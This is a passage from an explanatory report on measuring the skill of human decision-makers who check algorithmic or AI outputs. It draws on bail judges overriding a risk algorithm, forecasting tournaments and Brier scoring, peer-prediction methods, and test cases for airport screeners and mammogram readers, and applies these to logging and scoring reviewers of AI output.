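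If reviewers also score their suspicion from 0 to 100, the team can draw more of each person's curve. It counts every item scored above 80 as a flag and calculates the two rates, then repeats this for 60, 40 and 20. It can also count the real faults among the 100 items each reviewer scored highest. Researchers make a similar comparison between bail judges and an algorithm at an equal release rate. B would do as well as A on this measure, and C would do worse.

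Small differences between reviewers take a lot of data to detect. C missed 34 faults per 1,000 items and A missed 30. Even if every miss were found, the team would need about 15,000 items from each to distinguish that gap from chance. Most teams will have to start by comparing groups, such as new and experienced reviewers, or the same reviewers with five minutes per item and with ten. Assigning the time limits at random would also test whether slower reading improves skill, which the radiologists' records could only suggest.

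## Bail judges who override a risk algorithm

In many American courts, judges see an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. They may override it, so their role is similar to that of a person overseeing an AI system. Court records later show which released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used such records to estimate whether judges' overrides led to better or worse results than the algorithm alone would have.

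The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm gives points for facts such as age at first arrest and number of pending charges, and it recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. They worked from a report that also contained facts the algorithm does not use, such as homelessness or details of the charge. They generally decided before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

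### Judge and algorithm at the same release rate

A judge who ranks defendants in exactly the same order as the algorithm still has to override it if the judge's threshold is different. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates are shares of released defendants. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 128 commit misconduct. The judge's figures are hypothetical, but the other two rates in the table are the study's estimates.

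| Who picks the 800 defendants to release | Cases of misconduct | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 128 | 16.0% |
| The algorithm, taking the 800 lowest risk scores | 104 | 13.0% |
| A lottery | 118 | 14.7% |

This judge's overrides lead to 24 more cases of misconduct than the algorithm's choices would, and 10 more than choosing defendants at random would. A judge who released the 80% of defendants the algorithm ranked as lowest risk would have a misconduct rate of 13.0%.

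### What detained defendants would have done

Court records contain the judge's 128 cases but not the algorithm's 104, because judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. This is called the selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues addressed it by using the court's rota, which gave judges working at comparable times a similar mix of defendants. If one judge had released everyone with a risk score below some cutoff, the misconduct rate among those people would be the algorithm's rate at that cutoff.

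Most judges detain at least a few low-scoring defendants, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate the misconduct rate if all of them were released. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate among low-scoring defendants against the share of them the judge released, fitted a straight line through the 62 points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) had used similar extrapolations to study racial gaps in New York City. Angelova and colleagues repeated the estimate at nine cutoffs. For the 84.5% of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8%.

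A rough check supports that figure. Judges released 88% of these low-risk defendants, and about 14% of those released committed misconduct. Across all released defendants, the rate was 15.9%. The algorithm would reach that rate only if more than a quarter of the low-risk defendants in jail committed misconduct when released, about twice the rate among those judges released.

### Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm

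On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 points), and the other 10% did better. Sixty-nine percent did worse than a lottery (standard error 14 points). Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

The unadjusted share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was only 76%. It rises to 90% because some judges with few cases look better than the algorithm by luck. Suppose a judge released 200 defendants, 12% of whom committed misconduct, when the algorithm's rate would have been 14%. The judge seems to be 2 points better, but that estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the true effects follow a bell curve with an average of +2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.9, which would put 90% of judges above zero, the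 best estimate for this judge is a weighted average:

0.41 × (−2.0) + 0.59 × 2.4 = +0.6

The judge is therefore more likely to be slightly worse than the algorithm than to be better. This adjustment, which statisticians call shrinkage, pulls the estimate for a judge further towards the average when the judge has fewer cases.

The comparison with a lottery is much less reliable than the comparison with the algorithm, as the researchers' alternative calculations show.

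| Calculation | Worse than the algorithm | Worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Curved line in place of a straight one | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Felony cases only | 78% | 14% |

The lottery's rate depends on the estimated risk of all defendants, including the riskiest, whom judges often detained. In the worked example, 147 of the 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct if everyone went free. The judge released 128 of them, which leaves 19 among the 200 in jail, or 9.5%, so the detained defendants would be safer than the released ones. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 point, so the number in jail who would commit misconduct could be anywhere from zero to about 39, or 20% of those detained.

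The same calculation with the study's averages implies that about 9% of detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. That seems low, because the algorithm had recommended detention for 42% of them, and 29% of the similar defendants whom judges released committed misconduct. There is good evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm, but it is uncertain whether most did worse than chance.

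### What distinguished the better judges

Angelova and colleagues called a judge "high-skill" if they estimated a less than 90% chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm. Nineteen of the 62 judges met this generous standard. Since only about 10% of the 62, or six judges, beat the algorithm, most of the 19 probably did not.

The 19 high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other 43, and for defendants with similar records. The researchers fitted a formula to each group's decisions using only the facts the algorithm used, much as Goldberg did with his psychologists. The two formulas produced nearly the same misconduct rate. The high-skill judges' actual rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than their formula's, while the other judges' rate was 2.8 points higher than theirs. Angelova and colleagues infer that the high-skill judges made good use of information the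 algorithm lacked, while for the other judges such information mostly added noise to their decisions.

Luck could produce part of this pattern, because the researchers sorted judges by the same outcomes they then compared. But judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise. Without that correction, first-half results explained only 8% of the variation in second-half results, so a judge's record is a poor guide to their next few hundred cases.

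The lower-skill judges were harsher towards defendants with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of misconduct. They were more lenient than the high-skill judges when the report listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though such factors did predict misconduct. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail, which requires guessing what the defendant can afford. In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the lower-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors, mainly race, while the high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

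Judges sometimes had a case in which police had arrested the defendant for a serious violent crime while that person was awaiting trial. Over the next four shifts, the lower-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the high-skill judges' rate barely changed. The difference between the groups narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.064). Across all judges, most of the additional detentions were of defendants whom the algorithm rated low-risk. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

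Experience, sex, race, party, a law degree and work as a prosecutor had no clear relationship with a judge's skill. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and the effect of their overrides on misconduct was 2.5 percentage points worse than that of other judges (standard error 0.7). That second difference is hard to dismiss as a chance result of testing several characteristics. It is an average, so it does not show that any particular former officer judges badly.

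### Mistakes that no preference can explain

Angelova and colleagues assume that they know what judges are trying to achieve. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, examines what can be shown with weaker assumptions. His test allows each judge to weigh detention against missed court dates in any way, and to know any number of things that the records omit. But it requires a list of characteristics, such as race, that may affect how much the judge wants to release someone. It assumes that everything else, such as a history of missed court dates, can affect only the judge's estimate of risk.

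Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants of one race with short criminal records and releases 60, of whom 6 miss court. A more lenient colleague sees 100 similar defendants and releases 95, of whom 8 miss court. Even if the 5 defendants the colleague detained would all have missed court, the total would be 13. So at most 7 of the 40 defendants the first judge detained, or 18%, would have missed court. Now suppose the first judge also releases some defendants of the same race with long records, and 30% of them miss court.

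Of the released defendants with long records, 30% missed court, while the detained defendants with short records had an average risk of at most 18%. No private information can justify this difference. If the judge estimated risks correctly and released everyone below some limit, the limit must have been at least 30%, and every detained defendant would have had a risk at least that high. The judge must therefore have misjudged the risk, unless the record itself affected how much the judge wanted to release someone.

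Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make such mistakes. This is a lower limit because the test doesn't count any error that some permitted preference could explain. The Jerusalem Post reports at least 32% for an analysis that also accounts for whether defendants can post the bail a judge sets. In a 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan finds that judges underreact to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. The 20% estimate does not contradict the 90% from the other city, because a judge can do worse than an algorithm without making any error that this test would detect.

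### Arrests, money bail and other aims

A measure that includes missed court dates could make judges look unskilled if they care most about violent crime, but 94% also did worse than the algorithm on arrests for violent crimes, and 91% did worse when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges may also have aims that the law doesn't allow. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. This would have counted as an improvement if judges were scored on how often they agreed with the algorithm.

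New arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because many offences lead to no arrest and police may watch some groups more closely than others. Scoring predictions against arrests therefore favours an algorithm that predicts these differences in policing over a judge who correctly discounts them. Missed court dates depend much less on policing, and 76% of judges still did worse than the algorithm on that measure.

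Money bail causes a different problem, because the study counts a defendant who cannot pay as detained by the judge. Among defendants released against the algorithm's advice, 82% had money bail set at their first hearing, so many of these "overrides" depended on whether the defendant could pay. The high-skill judges also ordered more drug treatment and supervision. If those measures prevented misconduct, part of the judges' apparent skill at predicting risk came from reducing it.

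In another court, the algorithm did worse than the judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering 1,891 first arrests. The judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit, and saw the algorithm's recommendation in a randomly selected subset of cases. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and always following it would have made decisions worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble. But the algorithm recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, and the trial did not equalise the two rates, so the algorithm may have ranked defendants well but used too strict a threshold.

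### Who should be allowed to override

If most judges' overrides do harm and a few judges' overrides help, a court could let only the skilled judges override the algorithm. The study's figures suggest that this would reduce misconduct only slightly more than ending overrides altogether. If all 62 judges followed the algorithm's ranking but kept their own release rates, misconduct would fall by 2.4 points. If the 19 high-skill judges could still override the algorithm and only the other 43 had to follow its ranking, misconduct would fall by about 2.7 points. The extra 0.3 points is probably an overestimate, because some of the 19 were classed as high-skill by luck.

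Selecting judges individually would also be unfair with records this short. Angelova and colleagues warn that estimates for single judges are generally too imprecise to show how each one performs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a judge is 2.4 points worse than the algorithm, a court would need outcomes for about 1,700 defendants whom that judge released. The average judge in the study released about 500 in three and a half years, so at that rate the court would need more than a decade of data. Defendants would also be treated unequally, because someone with a good reason for an exception could get one only if they happened to be assigned a judge with the power to grant it.

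Restricting judges' discretion by type of case avoids having to rank the judges. In the 2022 version of his paper, Rambachan simulated an algorithm that replaced error-prone judges only for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred. A combined measure of missed court dates and detention was never worse than under the existing system, and it improved by up to 20%. When the algorithm decided all of these judges' cases, the measure was up to 25% worse under some weightings of the two harms.

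Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to ignore race and to consider a defendant's finances before setting money bail. They also propose giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who committed misconduct, but they tested neither the training nor the feedback. Feedback about misconduct alone could make judges who already overreact to a single shocking case overreact more, so it should also cover defendants who came to court and stayed out of trouble.

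Better-worded advice is another option, but advice can change judges' decisions without improving their judgement of risk. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* finds that explicit recommendations of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) notes that judges' decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions did not. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences judges expect from certain decisions. For example, a judge might expect less blame for a release that the algorithm had recommended.

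### What a log of overrides should contain

To measure the value of a reviewer's overrides, an AI review team should save the AI's confidence or risk score for every output before the reviewer acts. The scale should be fine enough to show which outputs the AI would have accepted at any given acceptance rate. Suppose a reviewer accepts 800 of 1,000 outputs, 40 of them faulty, and the 800 outputs with the best AI scores include 56 faulty ones. The overrides then reduced the number of faulty outputs accepted by 16. This calculation doesn't use the number of disagreements. If the AI produces no usable score, the team can compare the reviewer with random selection. If the whole batch contains 80 faulty outputs, 800 chosen at random would include about 64, compared with the reviewer's 40.

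The log should also record what the reviewer knew that the AI did not. Reviewers should give their reason for an override when they make it, before anyone knows the outcome. The team can then check which kinds of reasons tend to be right. This takes far less data than ranking every reviewer. The team should also note when each reviewer learned of a serious incident, so it can test for overreactions like the bail judges'.

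A court cannot find out what a detained defendant would have done if released, but a review team can often check a rejected AI output safely, for example by running rejected code in an isolated test environment. If the team blindly rechecks a random sample of rejections, it does not need to extrapolate from some reviewers to others.

Where such checks are impossible, the team can still measure the effect of the AI's advice by hiding it for a random half of the items, as in Dane County. Suppose each half contains 1,000 outputs, and reviewers accept 780 sound ones with the advice and 760 without it. Both halves contain about the same number of sound outputs, so the advice prevented about 20 wrongful rejections, though nobody knows how many remain. The team would also have to count the faulty outputs accepted in each half, because the advice may have made reviewers more likely to accept any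 output, sound or faulty.

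## Forecasting tournaments: scoring judges against later events

When a bail judge detains a defendant, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. Forecasts about world affairs rarely have this problem. In September 2011, for example, participants in an American research project began estimating the chance that Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of the year. Serbia missed the deadline, and the researchers could score every forecast because they learned the outcome regardless of what anyone had predicted.

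In a forecasting tournament, the organisers ask many people for probabilities on the same questions, then wait to see what happens. Because the questions are the same, the organisers can compare forecasters without first showing that each received a similar mix of cases.

### The Good Judgment Project

The question about Serbia came from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project won by a wide margin every year. Its thousands of forecasters answered hundreds of questions, on subjects from bond yields to Ebola, and could update their forecasts at any time. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Forecasting Tournaments* that such contests can show which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate, and on which topics.

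The project also ran experiments within the tournament, randomly assigning some forecasters to a tutorial in probabilistic reasoning and some to teams whose members could debate one another's forecasts. At the end of each year, it named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and placed them in elite teams for the following year.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

The tournament used the Brier score. For a yes/no question, it is

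Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% earns 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the forecaster can expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives an expected score of 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. In general, if the forecaster believes q and reports r,

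expected score = q × (1 − q) + (r − q)²

which is lowest when r equals q. The squaring is essential. If the penalty were simply the distance between forecast and outcome, the honest forecaster would expect 0.42 and one who claimed certainty would expect only 0.30.

A prize for first place can undo this incentive. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 5% chance but reports 0% has a slightly worse expected score but a 95% chance of beating an honest rival on that question. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, suspect that this tempted the superforecasters, whose average forecasts shortly before questions closed were below the true frequency of events. An organisation that scores its reviewers should therefore reward them for their scores rather than their ranks.

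### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The two are separate, as three invented forecasters show. All three give probabilities for the same 100 events, 20 of which happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
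|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 20% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| K | 60% on 20 questions (12 happen), 10% on the other 80 (8 happen) | 0 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| L | 90% on K's 20 questions, 0% on the other 80 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.146 |

The columns are linked by a formula:

Brier score = 0.16 + calibration error − discrimination

The 0.16 is the score for always forecasting the overall frequency of 20% (0.2 × 0.8). Calibration error is the average squared gap between a forecast and how often events given that forecast happen. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall 20%.

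J's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which events to prepare for, because J gives every question the same number. L sorts the questions exactly as well as K, but L's forecasts are too extreme. A team can correct them with a rule that turns 90% into 60% and 0% into 10%, but no rule can make J's forecasts distinguish one question from another. The difference between calibration and the ability to sort questions resembles the difference between an overseer's threshold and skill.

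### Telling skill from luck

K's advantage over J is 0.04 points, as large as the gap between untrained teams and untrained individuals in the Good Judgment Project. J may still do better on any one question. For an 80% chance of detecting K's advantage, a tournament would need both to answer about 180 unrelated questions. Detecting K's advantage over L would take about 250. If K's advantage over J were half as large, detecting it would take about four times as many questions. Related questions, such as two about the same war, provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

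*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers a two-year tournament in which 743 forecasters made predictions about 199 events. It describes the forecasters' skill as "surprisingly consistent over time".

The superforecasters were chosen for an excellent year and probably owed some of it to luck, so their results should have fallen back towards the average the next year. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, this did not happen in either of two successive years, which luck alone cannot explain. But the superforecasters had also begun working together in elite teams, which could have offset some of the expected decline, so the result doesn't show how stable each person's own skill was.

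### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers wanted to know why some groups in the tournament forecast better than others. Their Bias–Information–Noise (BIN) model divides accuracy into three parts, which they illustrate with forecasters estimating the chance that a fair coin tossed twice will land heads both times.

| What the forecaster does | Forecast | Average Brier score |
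|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about either toss | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Learns the result of the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Knows nothing, but wrongly thinks heads comes up 60% of the time | Always 36% | 0.200 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

When forecasters estimate the chance that two coin tosses will both land heads, learning the first toss adds information, believing the coin is lopsided adds bias, and reacting to an unrelated toss adds noise. The informed forecaster and the noisy one both say 0% half the time and 50% half the time. Only the outcomes distinguish them, because two heads follow the informed forecaster's 50% forecasts more often than their 0% forecasts, which isn't true of the noisy forecaster.

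In the model, an event happens if the sum of all the signals that bear on it, past and future, is positive. Call this sum S. Each forecaster sees some of these signals, along with irrelevant ones, and forms a personal total, T. The parts are then

bias = average of T − average of S

information = covariance of T and S

noise = variance of T − covariance of T and S

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. S is scaled to have a variance of 1, so information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything. Nobody can observe S or T, but the researchers can estimate bias, information and noise from many forecasts about many events. A group has an upward bias if the average probability it gives to changes in world affairs is higher than their true frequency, which was about 19%. It has information if its forecasts are higher for events that happen than for events that don't.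 The remaining variation is noise.

The BIN model counts any variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome as noise, whereas a noise audit compares judgements of the same case and needs no outcomes. The model also counts overconfidence as noise, because random error makes forecasts too extreme. A forecaster like L, who always exaggerates in both directions, would therefore look noisy.

The model was fitted to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. The table gives the estimated reduction in the comparison group's Brier score from each part.

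| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training, for teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Teamwork, for untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |
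| Superforecasters compared with untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 50% |

The project designed its training to reduce biases such as ignoring how often similar events happen, but almost all of the benefit came from reducing noise. Overconfidence counts as noise in the model, so part of that benefit may have come from people learning to avoid extreme probabilities. Teamwork did reduce bias, perhaps because the project had warned teams about groupthink and told them to question one another's arguments.

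The last two rows need more caution because superforecasters were selected for their accuracy, not assigned at random. Selecting people for low Brier scores almost guarantees that they will have little noise. The model also underestimates superforecasters' accuracy. It implies a Brier score 47% below that of untrained individuals, but the actual scores were 0.08 for superforecasters and 0.19 for untrained individuals, a difference of almost 60%. The shares in the table therefore describe only the part of the gain that the model reproduces.

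The model has to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they were aware, they would correct for both, and their forecasts would look the same as those of people with less information. The model also treats everyone in a group as interchangeable, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular forecaster is noisy.

### Combining and correcting forecasts

The simplest correction is to average the judges' forecasts. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021) finds that a simple average helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

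An organiser can give more weight to forecasters with better records. One simple scheme weights each person in proportion to 1 divided by their average Brier score. J and K would then get weights of 43% and 57%, and if J said 20% and K said 60%, the combined forecast would be 43% instead of 40%. Such weights change the combined forecast little unless the records are far apart. They are based on how events turned out, whereas the Dawid–Skene method weights doctors by their agreement with colleagues. But a record of 20 or 30 questions is mostly luck, so an organiser should keep the weights nearly equal until the records are longer.

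Averages also tend to be too cautious. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters have each found a different clue that favours it by 7 to 3. Both say 70%, so the average is 70%. Someone who knew both clues would multiply the odds, which gives 49 to 9, or 84%. Organisers can correct for this by pushing the average p towards 0 or 1:

adjusted forecast = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

With a = 2, 70% becomes 84% and 30% becomes 16%. But if both forecasters had read the same news report, they would have only one clue between them, and 70% would already be right. The organiser has to find a suitable value of a from past questions. Reviewers who have all read the same AI explanation share much of their evidence, so a team should be cautious about moving their average further from 50%.

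Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that statistical algorithms improved the project's combined forecasts, and that the algorithms and psychological methods together produced the best forecasts two years in a row.

Other corrections work on individuals. Recalibration replaces each probability a person states with how often events happened when that person gave that probability in the past, as with L. It needs many past forecasts at each probability level, and a team should test it on new questions, because a rule fitted to a short record will partly fit chance. Training takes less data. The project's tutorial told people to look for comparable past events, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The tutorial lowered the Brier score of people working alone from 0.21 to 0.19, and working in a team lowered trained people's score further, to 0.14.

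### Questions with no timely answer

Scoring forecasts this way requires an event that settles the question. Nobody can observe how many people would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a policy the government did not adopt, and some forecasts take decades to resolve. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose scoring such forecasts against other forecasts. The organiser divides people with good records into two separate groups and pays each person according to how closely their forecast matches the other group's median.

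A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and reach a sensible answer does best by working out that answer too. But everyone could also earn the full prize by agreeing on a lazy guess. Karger and colleagues show, in a simplified game, that agreeing on a guess fails if people know that at least one forecaster will always do the work and would reach the same answer as anyone else who did it. This strong assumption is the reason for recruiting forecasters who have already proved themselves on questions with known answers.

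In a preregistered experiment, 1,284 online participants each forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, such as the oil price and new COVID-19 cases in India. Karger and colleagues told one group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the real outcomes, and a second group that prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that prizes would be random. All the outcomes became known, so the researchers could check every participant's forecasts against them.

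The median error, on a scale where lower is better, was −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for the group scored on the superforecasters' answers and −0.34 for the group with random prizes. On a second measure, which used the full range of values people considered possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than scoring on outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61). Reciprocal scoring therefore seems to motivate people nearly as well as outcomes do, at least on short-term questions where historical data are easy to find.

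The researchers then asked two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters to estimate how 13 policies or policy combinations would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies for 2020 in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

This kind of agreement does not show that the answer is right. The same forecasters also estimated total deaths if policy did not change, which could later be checked. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died in 2021 by the end of September. A forecaster who predicted the higher figures would probably have earned less than one who shared the common mistake. The policy ranking also put a three-week stay-at-home order first among single measures. That is doubtful, since several later studies found only weak evidence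 for such orders, though this may be because real ones were less strict.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. If one reviewer notices a fault that everyone else will miss, the reviewer scores higher by leaving it out. To counter this, Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But the chances aren't independent for reviewers with the same training. In a survey after the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

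Other methods of this family, known as peer prediction, can protect a knowledgeable minority. Under Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of reviewers say that a contract drafted by an AI contains a legal error, when reviewers on average expected only 20% to say so. That answer scores ln(0.40 / 0.20) = +0.69. The other 60% answer "no error", but reviewers expected 80% to do so, so that answer scores ln(0.60 / 0.80) = −0.29. This can happen because people who know about an obscure error usually know that most others will miss it, while people who miss it expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

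According to Karger and colleagues, a 2017 study by Frank and others found that the method made people more honest in online surveys. But honest reviewers can still be wrong. If every reviewer believes the same falsehood, there is no minority to reward, and a minority with a shared misconception can look just as surprising as one with knowledge. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, treats scores of this kind as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for topics such as long-range scenarios, which seems right. An AI review team could use these scores to keep people working carefully between checks, but not to decide who was wrong.

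### People and AI scored by the same events

Since an event doesn't depend on who predicted it, a tournament can score people and machines in the same way. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on the platform Metaculus. The professionals, as a team, led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 1.25 points in the spring of 2026 and by 20 points a year before that.

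A statistical tie does not prove that the two are equally good. The spring comparison in *FutureEval Spring Results* used only 99 questions, too few to detect a modest difference in skill. On the summer's individual leaderboard, people took the top four places. Other comparisons are more favourable to AI. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases the conclusion in its title on a separate benchmark. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but considers it an open question how well this carries over to unusual ones, such as questions about what will happen if some condition is met.

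The bots' results also support choosing forecasters by their record. A team of all 274 bots did 12.08 points worse than the professionals, so adding many weak forecasters hurt the team's score far more than it helped.

These comparisons matter for oversight because they scored both sides against what later happened. When a professional forecast 60% and a bot forecast 30%, nobody had to decide in advance which to believe. A reviewer who disagrees with an AI could be judged just as fairly, as long as the disagreement is about something that will later become known.

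### Oversight judgements that can become forecasts

Many verdicts on AI output contain a prediction, which a review team can write out as a question with a deadline.

| Usual verdict | Forecast question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| This code change is safe | Will anyone reverse it or trace a fault to it within 30 days? | Code history and incident reports |
| This reply solves the customer's problem | Will the customer write again about the same problem within two weeks? | Support records |
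| This summary is accurate | Will two specialists working separately both find a serious error? | A blind check of a random sample |
| This new version is ready for release | Will its error rate in the first month exceed 2%? | Checks on a random sample of its output |

The summary question uses an expert ruling as the event to be predicted, so scores on it are only as reliable as the experts. Some judgements, such as whether a refusal was too cautious or which of two fair-minded answers is better, depend on values, so later events will not settle them.

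The selective labels problem also applies to forecasts about rejected output, so the team can score those forecasts only if it accepts or safely tests a random sample of that output.

For each item, the team writes down the rule for settling the question before anyone answers. The reviewer should give a probability before seeing the AI's, and may give another afterwards. The team saves both, along with the AI's probability, the time and the type of item. Suppose the AI gives a code change a 10% chance of being reversed and the reviewer says 40%. If someone reverses it, the squared error is 0.81 for the AI and 0.36 for the reviewer. If nobody does, it is 0.01 for the AI and 0.16 for the reviewer. Over many such changes, the reviewer will have the lower average error if more than 25% are reversed. A reviewer who always copies the AI's probability will have the same error as the AI, which shows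 that the review has added nothing.

Judging a reviewer's forecasts takes longer when the events are rare. If only 2% of accepted changes go wrong, and a reviewer can identify a tenth of the changes that contains half of the failures, the team would need outcomes for about 3,700 changes to have an 80% chance of showing that the reviewer forecasts better than someone who says 2% every time. The team would learn sooner from more common events, such as whether a colleague has to make any correction to the change, provided that these events are correlated with the serious failures.

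## Screeners and endoscopists: test cases and declining skill

An airport security officer may never see a bomb in their career, so later events can't show how many bombs that officer would miss. Airports therefore use software called threat image projection, which adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. If the officer raises the alarm, the screen shows that the threat was fake, and the officer checks the bag again with the fake image removed. If the officer lets the bag through, the screen shows that they missed a threat. The software logs each officer's results, so the airport can calculate individual detection rates. Alarms on unaltered bags give a rough false alarm rate.

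Everyone who reads mammograms (breast X-rays) for the British breast screening programme must take part in PERFORMS, a testing scheme separate from their daily work. A new test set appears twice a year, with sixty cases that include an unusually large number of difficult cancers (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). Readers know they are being tested, whereas airport officers don't know which bags are false.

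### How well test scores predict real work

*Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the test scores of 447 readers with three years of their screening records. Readers who found many cancers in practice had higher test scores than those who found few cancers and recalled many healthy women. But the link is weak. The study sorted readers into four groups by their screening results, and its published statistics imply that these groups explain only about 4% of the variation in test scores.

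The test is more useful for finding readers who do very badly. *The Relationship between Mammography Readers’ Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2020) reports that readers with unusually poor scores also did worse in the clinic. Among the women they recalled for more tests, the share who had cancer was about 18% lower than for other readers. Such readers are uncommon. *Breast imaging readers’ performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among readers who took the test in an international screening study, 2.7% had extremely low cancer detection and 1.8% wrongly recalled an extremely high number of healthy women.

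*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, a smaller study of 41 readers, found a much stronger correlation. Readers who caught more of the test's cancers tended to improve more in real cancer detection around the year they first took the test (correlation 0.69). But readers who raised more false alarms on the test also tended to improve more (the correlation with correctly clearing healthy women was −0.53), so some readers may have improved by lowering their threshold rather than by gaining skill.

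### Rare faults are easier to miss

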